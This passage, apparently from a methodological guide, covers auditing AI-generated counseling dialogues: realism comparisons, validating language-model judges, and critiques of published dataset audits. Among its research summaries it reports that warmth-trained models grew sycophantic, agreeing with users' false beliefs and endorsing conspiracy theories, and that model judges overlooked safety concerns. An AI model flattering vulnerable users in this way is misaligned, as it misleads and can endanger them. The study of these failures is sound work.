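| SmileChat, from *SMILE* | A model | 6 | 1.2% | Under 0.1% |

In KokoroChat, clients began with short messages, wrote longer ones as the session developed, and wrote shorter ones again toward the end. Generated clients tended to write their longest messages at the beginning. They also resisted the counselor less often. In two of the datasets, more than one in ten client utterances were requests for advice or help, compared with about one in a hundred in KokoroChat and AnnoMI.

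PsyDial is the most informative case because its sessions are as long as the human ones and its counselors' lines come from real sessions, but its clients still behave much like those in the fully generated datasets. This suggests that the problem lies largely in how models write clients, and that longer sessions alone would not fix it. However, the human sessions are a weak reference point, because KokoroChat is role-play and AnnoMI consists of demonstrations. Real clients may be even more hesitant or differ in other ways.

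For *Feel the Difference?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 76 CBT sessions from public video sites. They compared the 58 sessions about anxiety, self-esteem or relationships with ten sets of 58 AI-generated dialogues from CACTUS on the same problems. They used a dictionary of emotional words to score how pleasant and how intense the language was in each ten-word stretch. In all ten comparisons, both scores varied more for the real counselors than for the generated ones.

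The researchers also checked whether emotional tone rose and fell in similar ways across sessions. The pleasantness of clients' language had an average correlation of 0.22 between pairs of generated sessions, 0.015 between pairs of real sessions, and 0.014 between a real session and a generated one. Real sessions resemble one another as little as they resemble generated ones, so the low correlation between real and generated sessions is not evidence about realism, although Wang and colleagues interpret it as a failure to reproduce real emotional patterns. The higher correlation between generated sessions suggests that generated clients follow a somewhat standard course. The evidence is limited to one generated dataset and to real sessions that someone chose to put online, and the dictionary method used to score pleasantness can misread phrases such as "not happy".

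Gong and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They compared ESConv, their human reference, with AnnoMI, PsyDial and seven generated datasets, three of which they made themselves. ESConv contains 1,300 online conversations in which trained crowdworkers supported people with personal problems. The researchers used a language model to label the client's emotion and the counselor's strategy in each turn, then converted the emotions into distress scores.

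Some differences were large. The client's mood stayed negative, neutral or positive throughout in 0.8% of ESConv conversations, compared with 44% and 57% in two sets that the researchers generated by having two models talk to each other. Questions and suggestions together made up 94% of counselor turns in PsychEval, Pan and colleagues' multi-session dataset, while no single strategy made up more than 24% in ESConv.

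The researchers then tested whether clients responded to what the counselor did. They measured how much the counselor's strategy helped predict the client's next level of distress, beyond what the current level already predicted. Because clients might also improve simply as the session nears its end, they shuffled counselor turns among moments with the same client distress in the same fifth of the conversation, and subtracted the predictive information that remained. The result was 0.039 bits for the human dialogues in ESConv and 0.007 for dialogues that GPT-4o wrote from a standard prompt. Even in the human dialogues, knowing the counselor's strategy helps only a little in predicting what the client will feel next. Gong and colleagues worry that a model trained on the generated dialogues could learn when clients usually improve without learning which replies help them.

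More detailed prompts fixed only some of these problems:

| Measure | Original prompt | Revised prompt | ESConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point at which recovery begins (0 = start, 1 = end) | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Conversations that end positively | 53% | 58% | 67% |
| Evenness of counselor strategies (1 = all equally common) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Information from the counselor's strategy, in bits | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.039 |

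Each prompt produced 100 conversations per measure, so the five-point rise in positive endings could easily be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the experiment with three newer models, none closed even 15% of the gap in how closely clients' distress followed the counselor's strategy or emotion.

Part of the difference from ESConv is harmless. ESConv's supporters were peers, who talked about themselves in 12% of their turns. Professional norms discourage this, so a generated counselor who rarely does it may be following those norms more closely. But the PsychEval result is a problem for anyone who relies on a sample audit. Psychology researchers checked samples of that dataset, and the team regenerated or corrected weak passages, yet its counselors still did little except ask questions and make suggestions.

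Comparisons with real sessions can also mislead. *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* compared 200 real and 200 generated sessions of prolonged exposure and found almost identical rates of switching between speakers, 0.99 and 0.98. This match means little, because the researchers had merged consecutive turns by the same speaker, which forces the speakers to alternate. Utterance length is more informative, and utterances in the real sessions were three times as long on average. The researchers also interpreted very small p-values as evidence that generated sessions matched real ones on seven therapeutic measures, including how therapists handled avoidance, but in the test they used, small p-values indicate a difference. The test found no clear difference in how clients' distress ratings changed during a session, which the researchers interpreted as a weakness of the generated data.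 The clinical review, which found a generated therapist using the distress scale incorrectly, is better evidence about distress monitoring.

### From good transcripts to a safe model

A dataset with no visible faults may still produce an unsafe model, because training can change behavior that doesn't appear in the dialogues. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to give warmer responses. A psychologist checking the training examples for empathy would have had little reason to fail them, but the models' error rates on safety-related tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The models endorsed conspiracy theories and gave poor medical advice more often. They also became more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when users sounded sad.

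How clients behave in the data may also affect safety. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) paired warm, calming replies with skeptical and blunt users. Models trained on these conversations gave fewer harmful responses than models trained on ordinary empathetic dialogues. If this result also holds for counseling, the overly cooperative clients in generated datasets are a safety problem as well as a realism problem.

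The team has to test the trained model itself to find out how it behaves. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) assembled more than 2,000 user messages from 12 public datasets and assessed five models' responses with a protocol designed by experts. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) used longer conversations, covering 2,160 crisis scenarios. It gave four models a series of prewritten user messages and kept each model's replies in the conversation. Three of the four did much worse at the most extreme stage, which involved only homicide, possibly because their safety training had concentrated on more moderate cases. A model trained on counseling dialogues with only mild crises could have the same weakness, even if every dialogue passed its audit.

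Prewritten user messages don't change in response to the model, and simulated users, which do respond, are often too agreeable. Tests also stop being useful once every model passes. Stamatis and colleagues ran four published tests on Ash and six general-purpose models, and all seven scored close to 100% on two of them. Real users are less predictable. One had invented a code of shapes and colors for self-harm and levels of danger, and Ash's safety classifier did not recognize it when the user later relied on the code alone. A team therefore needs to keep reviewing real conversations after release, with users' consent and privacy protections.

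None of these tests shows that a model helps anyone. A chatbot can give a suicidal person the right phone number without that person calling it or feeling any better. *CounselTraj* trained a counseling model on dialogues it had generated, and model judges gave the new model 4.70 out of 5 in sessions with simulated clients, against 3.82 for the best of nine existing models. The new model was built on a newer base model than that competitor, so the training data may not account for the whole difference. The paper also cautions that its evaluations measure dialogue quality, not clinical effectiveness. Measuring effectiveness takes a controlled trial that compares the symptoms of people who use the model with those of similar people who do not.

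### The case for small audits

Small audits are good at finding common defects. If one dialogue in ten has a serious fault and raters catch 70% of such faults, reading 20 dialogues gives a 77% chance of flagging at least one, and reading 100 makes a flag almost certain. A team can read 20, revise the generation prompt, and read 20 new ones, which will often improve the dataset more than a single audit of 100 at the end. The team still needs to audit a random sample of the final version.

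Finding a defect is useful even when the repair is incomplete. *CounselTraj* identified short, abrupt sessions in existing datasets, expanded some of them, and asked three psychology students to compare the original and expanded versions. The students preferred the expanded dialogues in 71% to 76% of their judgments. In a separate comparison with dialogues from professional books, they preferred the book dialogues 46% of the time and the expanded dialogues 28%, with the rest tied.

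Defenders of small audits can also point out that a larger audit would not have solved the problem with PsychEval, because psychologists who judge one session at a time are unlikely to notice how often the same strategies recur. A program can count many such patterns across all 10,000 dialogues at almost no cost. In PsyDTCorpus, for example, 67% of counselor utterances end with a question mark, and a psychologist can judge whether that is too many.

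## Extending an expert audit with language-model judges

A program can count question marks in 10,000 dialogues, but it can't assess whether a counselor responded properly to a mention of suicide. A language-model judge can attempt this for every dialogue, using the experts' rubric. Because the judge makes mistakes, the share of dialogues it passes is not a reliable estimate of the true pass rate. But a team can use its verdicts to choose which dialogues the experts read, then use the experts' ratings to correct that estimate.

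### The procedure

The team first finalizes the dataset and writes the judge's instructions from the experts' questions, using the same definitions and borderline examples. Bentley and colleagues, for instance, gave the VERA-MH judges the same 30-item form that their clinicians used. The team should refine the instructions on practice dialogues left out of the audit, because a judge tuned on the audit sample will look more accurate than it is.

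The judge then rates every dialogue pass or fail, and the team draws one random sample from the dialogues the judge failed and another from those it passed. Experts rate both samples in one shuffled batch without seeing the judge's verdicts. The two groups are strata, so the team weights each group's failure rate by that group's share of the dataset.

Suppose a judge flags 800 dialogues in another dataset of 10,000. Experts read 200 of the flagged dialogues and 400 of the others:

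| Judge's verdict | Dialogues | Experts read | Experts fail | Failure rate | Implied failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 800 | 200 | 120 | 60% | 480 |
| Pass | 9,200 | 400 | 4 | 1% | 92 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 124 | | 572 |

The estimated failure rate is 5.7%, lower than the 8% that the judge flagged, because the judge wrongly flagged about 320 sound dialogues and missed only about 92 defective ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge overstates the rate of a rare outcome and understates the rate of a common one. With the error rates in this example, the judge would overstate a true failure rate below about 17% and understate one above it.

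The standard error combines the uncertainty from both samples:

√(0.08² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200 + 0.92² × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 400) = 0.0054

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about one percentage point and an interval from 4.7% to 6.8%. This formula is less reliable with only four failures. Combining the Wilson limits for each group gives a slightly higher interval, from 4.9% to 7.2%.

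Without the judge, 600 dialogues drawn at random would give a margin of about 1.9 points, and the team would need to read nearly 1,900 to reduce it to one point. A bad judge would widen the margin but would not bias the estimate, because the experts' ratings determine the failure rate in each group. If the judge had flagged 800 dialogues at random, the margin would be about 2.1 points.

The judge also makes it practical to clean the dataset. If the team deletes all 800 flagged dialogues, it loses about 320 sound ones, but about 1% of the remaining 9,200 are failures (Wilson interval 0.4% to 2.5%).

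### Why experts must read the passes

Experts who read only the flagged dialogues would find most of the failures but underestimate the total. In the example, they would confirm 60% of the flags and estimate 480 failures, or 4.8% of the dataset, missing the other 92 failures.

The number of missed failures could be far higher without changing the experts' results. If 10% of the dialogues that the judge passed were defective, there would be 920 missed failures and the true failure rate would be 14%, but the experts would still confirm 120 of 200 flags. Checking only flagged dialogues shows how many flags are correct, but not how many failures the judge missed.

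Based on the sample of passes, the judge's estimated sensitivity is 480 ÷ 572, or 84%. This estimate is rough because it depends on only four missed failures. The Wilson limits for 4 in 400 imply between about 36 and 234 missed failures in the dataset, and so a sensitivity between 67% and 93%. Even if the experts had found no failures among the 400 passes, the rule of three would allow for up to 69 missed failures in the dataset.

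### How judges compare with human raters

Several studies, including the tests of VERA-MH and MHSafeEval, have compared language-model judges with people trained in mental health. Two others are *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a benchmark called MentalBench, and *PsychAgent* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents an AI counselor.

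| Study | Judges | Human raters | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Six clinicians, three per conversation | 90 simulated conversations, mostly involving suicide risk |
| MHSafeEval | GPT-4o-mini | Two experts | 100 simulated counseling dialogues |
| MentalBench | GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Three experts with psychiatric training | 1,000 messages with ten replies each |
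| PsychAgent | Gemini 3 | Two graduate students with psychology training | 522 sessions by three AI counselors |

All of these judges are older than the best models available in late 2026. A current model may do better, but a team would have to test that.

The VERA-MH results are the most encouraging. Krippendorff's alpha between each judge and the clinicians' consensus was between 0.77 and 0.82, compared with 0.77 among the clinicians themselves. The judges were less reliable at finding the worst behavior. When the consensus was "high potential for harm", GPT-5.2 gave the same rating 84.9% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 77.4%. Sonnet 4.5 also had the highest alpha of the four judges, so a team that chose its judge by alpha alone would have picked the one that missed the most of these ratings. The consensus probably included only about 100 of them, so the difference between the two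 judges could be chance.

Running the same judge again would have helped little. Each judge's alpha with itself across five runs was between 0.92 and 0.98, so it mostly repeated its mistakes.

In MHSafeEval, Lee and colleagues asked two experts to decide independently whether each dialogue was harmful. The first gave a clear verdict on 91 of the 100, and the judge agreed with 86.8% of these verdicts, but kappa was only 0.33. The published percentages imply these counts:

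| | Expert: harmful | Expert: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 75 | 5 |
| Judge: not harmful | 7 | 4 |

The prevalence effect lowers kappa here too, although this time the harmless dialogues are the rare ones. But the low kappa also reflects the judge's tendency to flag harmless dialogues. A judge that called every dialogue harmful would have agreed with the first expert 90% of the time, more often than GPT-4o-mini did. GPT-4o-mini flagged five of the nine dialogues that this expert considered harmless. It had 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.39 with the second expert, and flagged 14 of the 23 dialogues that expert considered harmless. These samples are small, but a judge that flagged half of all harmless dialogues would produce thousands of false flags in a dataset of 10,000.

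Lee and colleagues also had a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reassess the counselors' turns to check whether judges favored their own model family. They found no clear sign of favoritism, but the two judges agreed on 62% of verdicts for one counselor model and only 41% for another, which raises doubts about their accuracy. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate was at least 19% for the first model and 30% for the second. Because no expert rated the disputed turns, nobody knows which judge was wrong more often.

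The judges' leniency was the main problem in MentalBench. The judges and experts scored replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, and the judges' average was higher in 26 of the 28 combinations of judge and quality. GPT-4o gave an average of 4.78 for empathy, compared with the experts' 3.96. The gap for safety was only 0.12 to 0.25 points, but the experts' average of about 4.7 left little room for a larger one.

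Badawi and colleagues found that language-model judges ranked the sources of the replies much as experts did on guidance and informativeness, with ICCs for consistency of 0.85 to 0.95. For safety, the ICCs were between 0.26 and 0.69. The researchers calculated these values from each source's average over 1,000 conversations, so even the high ones do not show that a judge can find a bad reply. On single replies, the published errors imply that judges' guidance scores typically differed from the experts' by about a point or slightly more. A judge like this could help a team choose between two generators but would be poor at filtering individual dialogues.

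*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports similar leniency on safety by model judges. In the study, 100 mental health professionals evaluated answers that GPT-4, Llama 3, Gemini and human therapists gave to patients' questions. Model judges tended to overrate the models' answers and overlook safety concerns that the professionals had raised.

PsychAgent's judge agreed with each of the two human raters more than they agreed with each other. The raters, both students, and the judge, Gemini 3, scored counselors from 1 to 5 on ethics, interaction, intervention and perception. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.675 between the students, 0.770 between the judge and student A, and 0.877 between the judge and student B. Yang and colleagues conclude that the judge resembled student B more than a neutral standard. Its differences from student A also varied by counselor. On average, it scored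 one of the three AI counselors 0.17 points lower than student A did and another 0.10 points higher, which could distort a close comparison between the two.

### Errors that judges and experts share

Choosing a language-model judge by its agreement with experts can favor a less useful judge, so one that agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other may not be as good as another expert.

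Suppose 100 dialogues are defective and the experts catch 70 of them. If a language-model judge catches exactly the same 70, its sensitivity measured against the experts' labels is 100%, but it adds nothing to their findings. Suppose a second judge also catches 70, but its misses are unrelated to the experts'. It catches about 49 of the experts' 70, so its measured sensitivity is only 70%. The other 21 or so are real failures that the experts missed, but they are counted as false positives because the experts passed them.

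*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the general point that when experts' labels contain errors, a judge's measured accuracy is only its agreement with the experts. This can be corrected statistically if the experts' error rates are known and the judge's errors are independent of theirs. That independence is doubtful in a counseling audit because the judge uses the experts' rubric, including any gaps in it. For example, both could miss a polite reply that implicitly endorses a false belief.

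The 5.7% estimate also depends on how well the experts recognize failures. If they miss 30% of the failures they read in each group and never fail a sound dialogue, the true rate is about 8.2%.

Adding judges does not necessarily improve an audit. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used three judges from different companies to score 20 models on mental health conversations, and the judges ranked the models almost identically. This suggests that the ranking does not depend on which company's judge a team uses, but all three judges could still miss the same fault.

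A better test is to give the judge the same dialogues with planted failures that the experts receive, including subtle failures that a specialist identified and the regular raters tend to miss. The team can also ask a clinician from outside the panel to reread the flags that the experts rejected. In the worked example, the experts rejected 80 of the 200 flags they read, and some of those 80 may be real failures that only the judge detected.

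### Judges related to the generator

A judge from the same model family as the generator may share its tendencies. If both treat a crisis line number as a sufficient response to suicidal thoughts, the judge will pass replies that offer nothing more. The judge might also score replies written in the family's style higher.

In *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026), a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model's replies to dangerous requests. The researchers considered the risk that the judge would favor a related model, and tested three judges against two human raters, a psychology PhD student and a business informatics student, on 50 replies. They chose the Qwen judge because it agreed best with both raters, with kappas of 0.57 and 0.61. But its ratings of whether a reply used a recognizable psychological strategy were 0.94 points higher than the psychology student's and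 0.56 points higher than the business informatics student's, on a five-point scale.

Qwen wrote all 50 replies, so this test could not show whether the judge overrates replies in general or only those from its own model family. To find out, a team needs expert ratings of dialogues from the judge's family and from other families. It can then compare how far the judge's scores exceed the experts' in each group.

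VERA-MH's conversations came from several models, but they provide mixed evidence about models judging their own conversations. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians' consensus at an alpha of 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 on those with Gemini 3. However, the clinicians also agreed with one another most about GPT-4o's conversations, and the other judges showed a similar pattern, so these conversations may have been easier to rate. Bentley and colleagues still advise against using a model, or another from its family, as the only judge of its conversations, and suggest combining results from several judges.

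Even a judge unrelated to the generator can be too closely connected to the dataset. If a team has already used a judge to filter its dialogues, the same judge with the same instructions will flag few of those that remain, because the team has already removed the ones it flagged. Selecting the best of several drafts causes a similar problem. Yang and colleagues trained PsychAgent on whichever of eight candidate sessions a model judge scored highest. Some sessions score highest because the judge overrated them, so the winning scores are too high on average. An audit of filtered or selected dialogues therefore needs a different judge, and experts still need to read some of the dialogues that judge passes.

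### When to validate the judge again

If experts read new samples of flags and passes from every dataset, the method in the worked example validates the judge each time. A team that wants to reuse a judge without new expert ratings has to assume that its error rates are still the same. Lee, Zeng and colleagues use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Expressed in terms of failures, it is:

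True failure rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Specificity is the share of sound dialogues that the judge passes, about 96.6% in the example. With 8% flagged and a sensitivity of 83.9%, the formula gives 5.7% again.

When failures are rare, the corrected failure rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the team had estimated specificity from only 100 sound dialogues and the judge had passed 97, the Wilson interval would be 91.5% to 99.0%. The corrected rate would then be 8.4% at the upper end of the interval and below zero at the lower end. Sensitivity is also difficult to estimate because, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes, the number of failures in a random set of human-labeled items depends on how common failures are. At a failure rate of 5.7%, 100 dialogues would include only about six.

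The confidence interval has to include this uncertainty. In an example by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, with a judge that makes more errors than this one, an interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 human-labeled items, no matter how many items the judge rates. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the correction to a difference between two test conditions, with 48 labeled items for each, and reported an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points. More labeled items would narrow such an interval, but they also have to be representative of the new data.

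The correction still works if only the share of failures changes, but it gives a wrong estimate if the new failures are harder to recognize. Suppose 10% of a new generator's dialogues are failures, but the faults are subtler and the judge catches only 40% of them. If the judge's specificity is unchanged, it will flag 7.1% of the dialogues, and the old correction will convert that to an estimated failure rate of 4.5%. The new dataset would appear better than the first, although its true failure rate is nearly twice as high.

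The team therefore needs new expert ratings whenever it changes the judge's model, version or instructions, the rubric, or the cutoff between pass and fail. It also needs them when the dialogues come from a new generator, prompt or filter, or cover new topics, languages or kinds of client. Bentley and colleagues note that their results describe an earlier version of VERA-MH and that updated versions need validation too.

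A company may also update an online model without changing its name. To detect this, a team can keep about 100 expert-rated dialogues, including known failures, and run the judge on them before each use. If its verdicts change more than they normally do between runs, the old error rates no longer apply. Unchanged verdicts show only that the judge still rates those dialogues the same way, so a new kind of dialogue still needs new expert ratings.

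## Judging a published audit

Papers that present a counseling dataset often describe its expert audit in only a paragraph and a table of average scores. Anyone deciding whether to train on the data has to work out what the experts read, which questions they answered, and whether the scores are for the dialogues, since some expert ratings in these papers are of a chatbot trained on them.

The table compares six datasets. PACE contains Lee and colleagues' panic-attack sessions, and SQPsychConv contains the sessions that Vu and colleagues generated from questionnaires. PsyDTCorpus comes from *PsyDT* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4 to expand 5,000 questions and answers into dialogues in the style of one Chinese counselor, with 12 of that counselor's sessions as examples.

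| Dataset | Size | What the experts read | Raters | Result | Agreement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PSY-STEP* | 6,425 dialogues | 130 at random | Three mental health professionals | Means of 4.83 to 4.96 out of 5 on six questions | None given with the scores | The spread of scores; a safety question |
| PACE | 8,263 dialogues | 100 at random | Three mental health professionals | Means of 3.75 to 4.17 out of 5 on five qualities | Gwet's AC2 of 0.86, on 130 dialogues | Questions about the crisis protocol |
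| *KMI* | 1,000 dialogues | 100, plus 210 single utterances | Four certified counseling psychologists | Means of 3.74 to 4.65 out of 5 on nine criteria; 96% of labels correct | None given with the scores | Weighting by topic; margins of error |
| PsyDTCorpus | 5,000 dialogues | 50, plus 50 from each of three other datasets | Four psychology postgraduates and a psychotherapist | Means of 8.12 to 8.69 out of 10 on four qualities | Fleiss' kappa of 0.40 to 0.55 | Agreement within PsyDTCorpus; a count of unsafe dialogues |
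| SQPsychConv | 14,630 dialogues, 2,090 from each of seven models | 35, five per model | One or two experts | Means of 13.3 to 16.4 out of 18 | None given with the scores | A question about suicide risk |
| *DiaCBT* | 2,613 dialogue segments | All 3,600 raw segments | Experts who screened and edited | 73% kept | None in the main text | A check of the segments that passed |

### Checking the results

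*PSY-STEP* has the highest scores, but if all three professionals scored all 130 dialogues, its lowest mean, 4.83, could include five dialogues that everyone gave a 1. Several of the six questions check whether the generator followed its instructions, for example by mentioning the client's stated problem or carrying out the planned actions. In an interview, one expert with a doctorate in clinical psychology called the dialogues particularly appropriate for intake sessions and other early or brief work, a limit that the averages do not show. The averages also do not show that *PSY-STEP* is better than PACE, because different people answered different questions about each.

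The SQPsychConv scores are too imprecise to rank the seven models that wrote the dialogues. Qwen2.5 came first with a mean of 16.4 and a standard deviation of 1.7. Because that mean comes from only five conversations, its 95% margin is about two points either way. Even the gap between Qwen2.5 and Nemotron, which tied for last at 13.3, could be due to chance. The nine criteria include using simple language and avoiding repetitive phrasing. None covers suicide risk, although many of the client profiles describe people with major depression.

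Vu and colleagues attribute the scoring to two experts in one passage and to one expert in another. If one expert had given whole-number scores to five conversations, each mean would be a multiple of 0.2. Five of the seven means, including 15.9 and 13.5, are not multiples of 0.2, but all seven are possible if two experts scored every conversation. In that case, agreement between the two experts would be easy to calculate.

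The same check works on *KMI*, where 95.0% of the "closed question" labels in a sample of 30 were correct. With one verdict per utterance, the accuracy could be 93.3% (28 correct) or 96.7% (29 correct), but not 95.0%. More than one expert must therefore have judged these labels, and the published accuracy averages over any disagreements.

The screening of *DiaCBT* and the sample checks on PsychEval, Pan and colleagues' multi-session dataset, were part of making the datasets. To find out how many faults remain in either, someone would have to audit a sample of the finished version.

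A large number of raters can also distract readers from a small number of dialogues. For *Thousand Voices of Trauma* (2025), a set of 3,000 generated trauma-therapy conversations, seven therapists assessed two transcripts. Their ratings can show how much therapists differ about those two, but give almost no information about the other 2,998. Even if both transcripts had been randomly chosen and flawless, a failure rate as high as 78% in the dataset could not be ruled out with 95% confidence.

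The expert raters of Graph2Counsel, a dataset that Mandal and colleagues built from six patients' transcripts, were also co-authors of the paper. Co-authors may know the guideline better than anyone else, but they have an interest in the result and may recognize their own dialogues in a comparison. Although their ratings are useful for finding faults, a claim that the dataset is good needs at least one rater with no stake in it.

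### Matching the agreement figure to the dialogues

An agreement statistic supports a result only if it comes from the same dialogues and the same questions. In Xie and colleagues' study, the five raters scored dialogues from four datasets, and the published kappas come from that comparison. PsyDTCorpus averaged more than 8 out of 10 on all four qualities, while the other three datasets mostly averaged between 5 and 6. A gap that large can produce a respectable kappa even if the raters don't agree about any individual dialogue.

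The published kappas of 0.40 to 0.55 do not show how much the raters agreed about PsyDTCorpus itself, because they cover all four datasets, and a difference in scores between datasets can raise kappa. Suppose each rater picked 8 or 9 at random, with equal probability, for every PsyDTCorpus dialogue, and 5 or 6 in the same way for every other dialogue. Two raters would agree half of the time, and chance agreement across the four datasets would be 0.31. Kappa would then be (0.50 − 0.31) ÷ (1 − 0.31), or about 0.27, even though it would be zero within each dataset. The published values are higher than 0.27, so the raters probably agreed on more than which dataset was better.

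An intraclass correlation would also have suited an 11-point scale better than Fleiss' kappa. Two of the five kappas are labeled with abbreviations that don't appear among the rated qualities, so readers have to guess that 0.435 is for therapy technique and 0.547 is for fluency. Safety is reported only as a tick for each dataset, without a kappa or percentage. If the tick means that the raters found no unsafe dialogue among the 50, up to about 6% of PsyDTCorpus, or nearly 300 dialogues, could still be unsafe.

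### A full appraisal of PACE

PACE is a good audit to examine closely because Lee and colleagues published how often the experts gave each score, as well as the averages.

Lee and colleagues drew 100 dialogues at random from the filtered training set. The dialogues are based on 9,997 client profiles, which the team made by varying 1,226 personal accounts of panic attacks from Reddit. A random sample of 100 would come from about 96 different accounts, so repetition is not a serious problem. The two filters removed 5.92% and 2.42% of the dialogues, which would leave about 9,200, but PACE contains only 8,263. A reader would want to know what happened to the other 900 or so before applying the audit to the whole dataset.

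The experts scored empathy, clarity, emotional appropriateness, directive support and encouragement. Lee and colleagues attribute this rubric to the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, but the source they cite is a case study of a parent training program. *DiaCBT* cites the same study for the scale.

The larger problem is that PACE is supposed to follow Psychological First Aid, but none of the five qualities measures whether it does. An adherence audit would check whether the counselor followed each step of the protocol, such as guiding the client to a safe place. The team wrote criteria for stabilizing the client and closing the session, but used them to compare chatbots. The audit also had no question about medical danger, such as whether the counselor considers an emergency before reassuring a client with chest pain.

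Three mental health professionals scored every dialogue. The published percentages confirm this, since each corresponds to a whole number out of 300 ratings per quality. Experience with Psychological First Aid would matter more here than in most audits, because a clinician used to longer therapy may find a counselor's short, firm instructions cold, even though the protocol calls for them.

**The scores.** The experts rated most dialogues "good" or "excellent", and only 14 of their 1,500 ratings were "poor". None was "very poor". The picture is less favorable by the standard that the team had set for its own filter. GPT-4o had already scored the dialogues on the same five qualities, and the team removed any dialogue with a score of 3 or lower. The experts gave many of the remaining dialogues a 3 or lower:

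| Quality | Experts' mean score | Expert ratings of 3 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Directive support | 4.17 | 10% |
| Encouragement | 4.05 | 20% |
| Empathy | 4.04 | 19% |
| Clarity | 3.88 | 30% |
| Emotional appropriateness | 3.75 | 37% |

A score of 3 means "fair", so these dialogues may still be acceptable. But the experts were clearly harsher than the filter, so a team that wanted every dialogue to score at least 4 could not rely on GPT-4o to remove those that fell short.

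For emotional appropriateness, 63% of ratings were 4 or higher. Treating the sample as 100 dialogues gives a cautious interval of 53% to 72%. The percentages don't show how the 111 low ratings (those below 4) were distributed. As few as six dialogues or as many as 55 could have received low ratings from two or more experts. A table of how many dialogues received zero, one, two or three low ratings would have given the actual number.

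AC2 measures agreement between raters. It is a version of Gwet's AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses. Lee and colleagues reported an AC2 of 0.861, with an interval from 0.827 to 0.895, for the 100 audited dialogues plus 30 "filtered examples". They used it to check GPT-4o's ratings, and it fell to 0.828 when they added the model as a fourth rater.

An AC2 of 0.861 is high, but raters could get about the same value without reading the dialogues. If three people drew their scores at random from the published distributions, AC2 on the five-point scale would average about 0.87. This comparison is rough because those distributions omit the 30 extra dialogues, and because some software leaves unused scores out of the scale, which would lower the random figure. Still, the published AC2 is weak evidence that the experts could tell better dialogues from worse ones. An intraclass correlation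 for the 100 audited dialogues would test this directly.

The audit supports only the claim that three professionals considered most PACE dialogues good or excellent on five general counseling qualities, with emotional appropriateness the weakest. It does not give a pass rate for Psychological First Aid or estimate how many dialogues could endanger a client.

### When experts prefer a dataset

Many papers report that experts preferred the new dataset to older ones, but a dataset can rank first in every comparison and still not meet the guideline.

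*KMI* is a clear example. The four psychologists scored it above two other datasets on every quality they compared. One was CounselGPT, a Korean dataset with no basis in motivational interviewing. The other was AnnoMI, a set of transcripts of human therapists demonstrating the method, machine-translated from English into Korean. AnnoMI scored 2.25 out of 5 for fluency, against 4.22 for *KMI*. The psychologists even rated *KMI*'s generated counselors as more like real therapists than AnnoMI's human ones, by 3.94 to 3.72. The researchers suggest that translation had damaged the human dialogues.

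In the coding manual for motivational interviewing, one reflection per question is "fair" and two are "good". *KMI*'s counselors produced 4,324 reflections and 2,414 questions, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. This is below the threshold for "good", even though the dataset beat both competitors. The ratio is only a small part of adherence, but unlike the comparison, it doesn't depend on which competitors the researchers chose.

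Comparisons of trained chatbots give even less direct evidence about the dialogues. For SmileChat, Qiu and colleagues' dataset, experts compared responses from a model trained on the data. Good responses would suggest that the model learned something useful from the dialogues, but they would not show how many dialogues were faulty, because a model's behavior also depends on its original training and may not reflect rare faults in the new data. Xie and colleagues' raters read 50 SmileChat dialogues and gave them average scores between 4.37 and 5.92 out of 10. This evidence is more direct, although it comes from a team presenting a competing dataset.

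Other studies show that experts' ratings of a dataset can be a poor guide to the chatbot trained on it. *KMI*'s experts gave its dialogues 3.74 for effectiveness but gave a chatbot trained on them 3.00, though the scores for partnership were almost the same. In Vu and colleagues' study, the experts gave their highest scores to conversations written by Qwen2.5, but the chatbot trained on those conversations did worst of the seven on a test of recognizing clients' specific core beliefs.

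The chatbots that experts preferred in the *PSY-STEP* and PACE papers were trained on the datasets and then on thousands of preferences collected in simulated sessions, so their success cannot be credited to the dialogues alone. Preference for the PACE chatbot also depended on who was judging. Counseling professionals preferred it to GPT-4o in 66% of comparisons and preferred GPT-4o in 30%, while people who had experienced panic or anxiety disorders were evenly split, at 42% each.

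A count of wins can include bad responses. Vu and colleagues' chatbot beat one trained on Psych8k, a set of rewritten counseling records, by 44 to 29 on 120 difficult prompts. The remaining 47 were draws, which the experts could choose when the replies were equally poor. They had no way to record that the better of two replies was also unacceptable. Asking them "Would you accept this reply?" after each comparison would have provided a pass rate with little extra work.

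### What to report

Most of these gaps are easy to avoid. The *Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies*, which Jan Kottner and colleagues published in 2011 for health research, recommend that researchers describe the raters and subjects, explain the sample size and selection, state whether ratings were independent, and report the uncertainty of every estimate. The checklist below adapts those points to generated dialogues and adds several that the guidelines do not cover, such as filtering, known failures and the rule for release.

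| Item | What to report |
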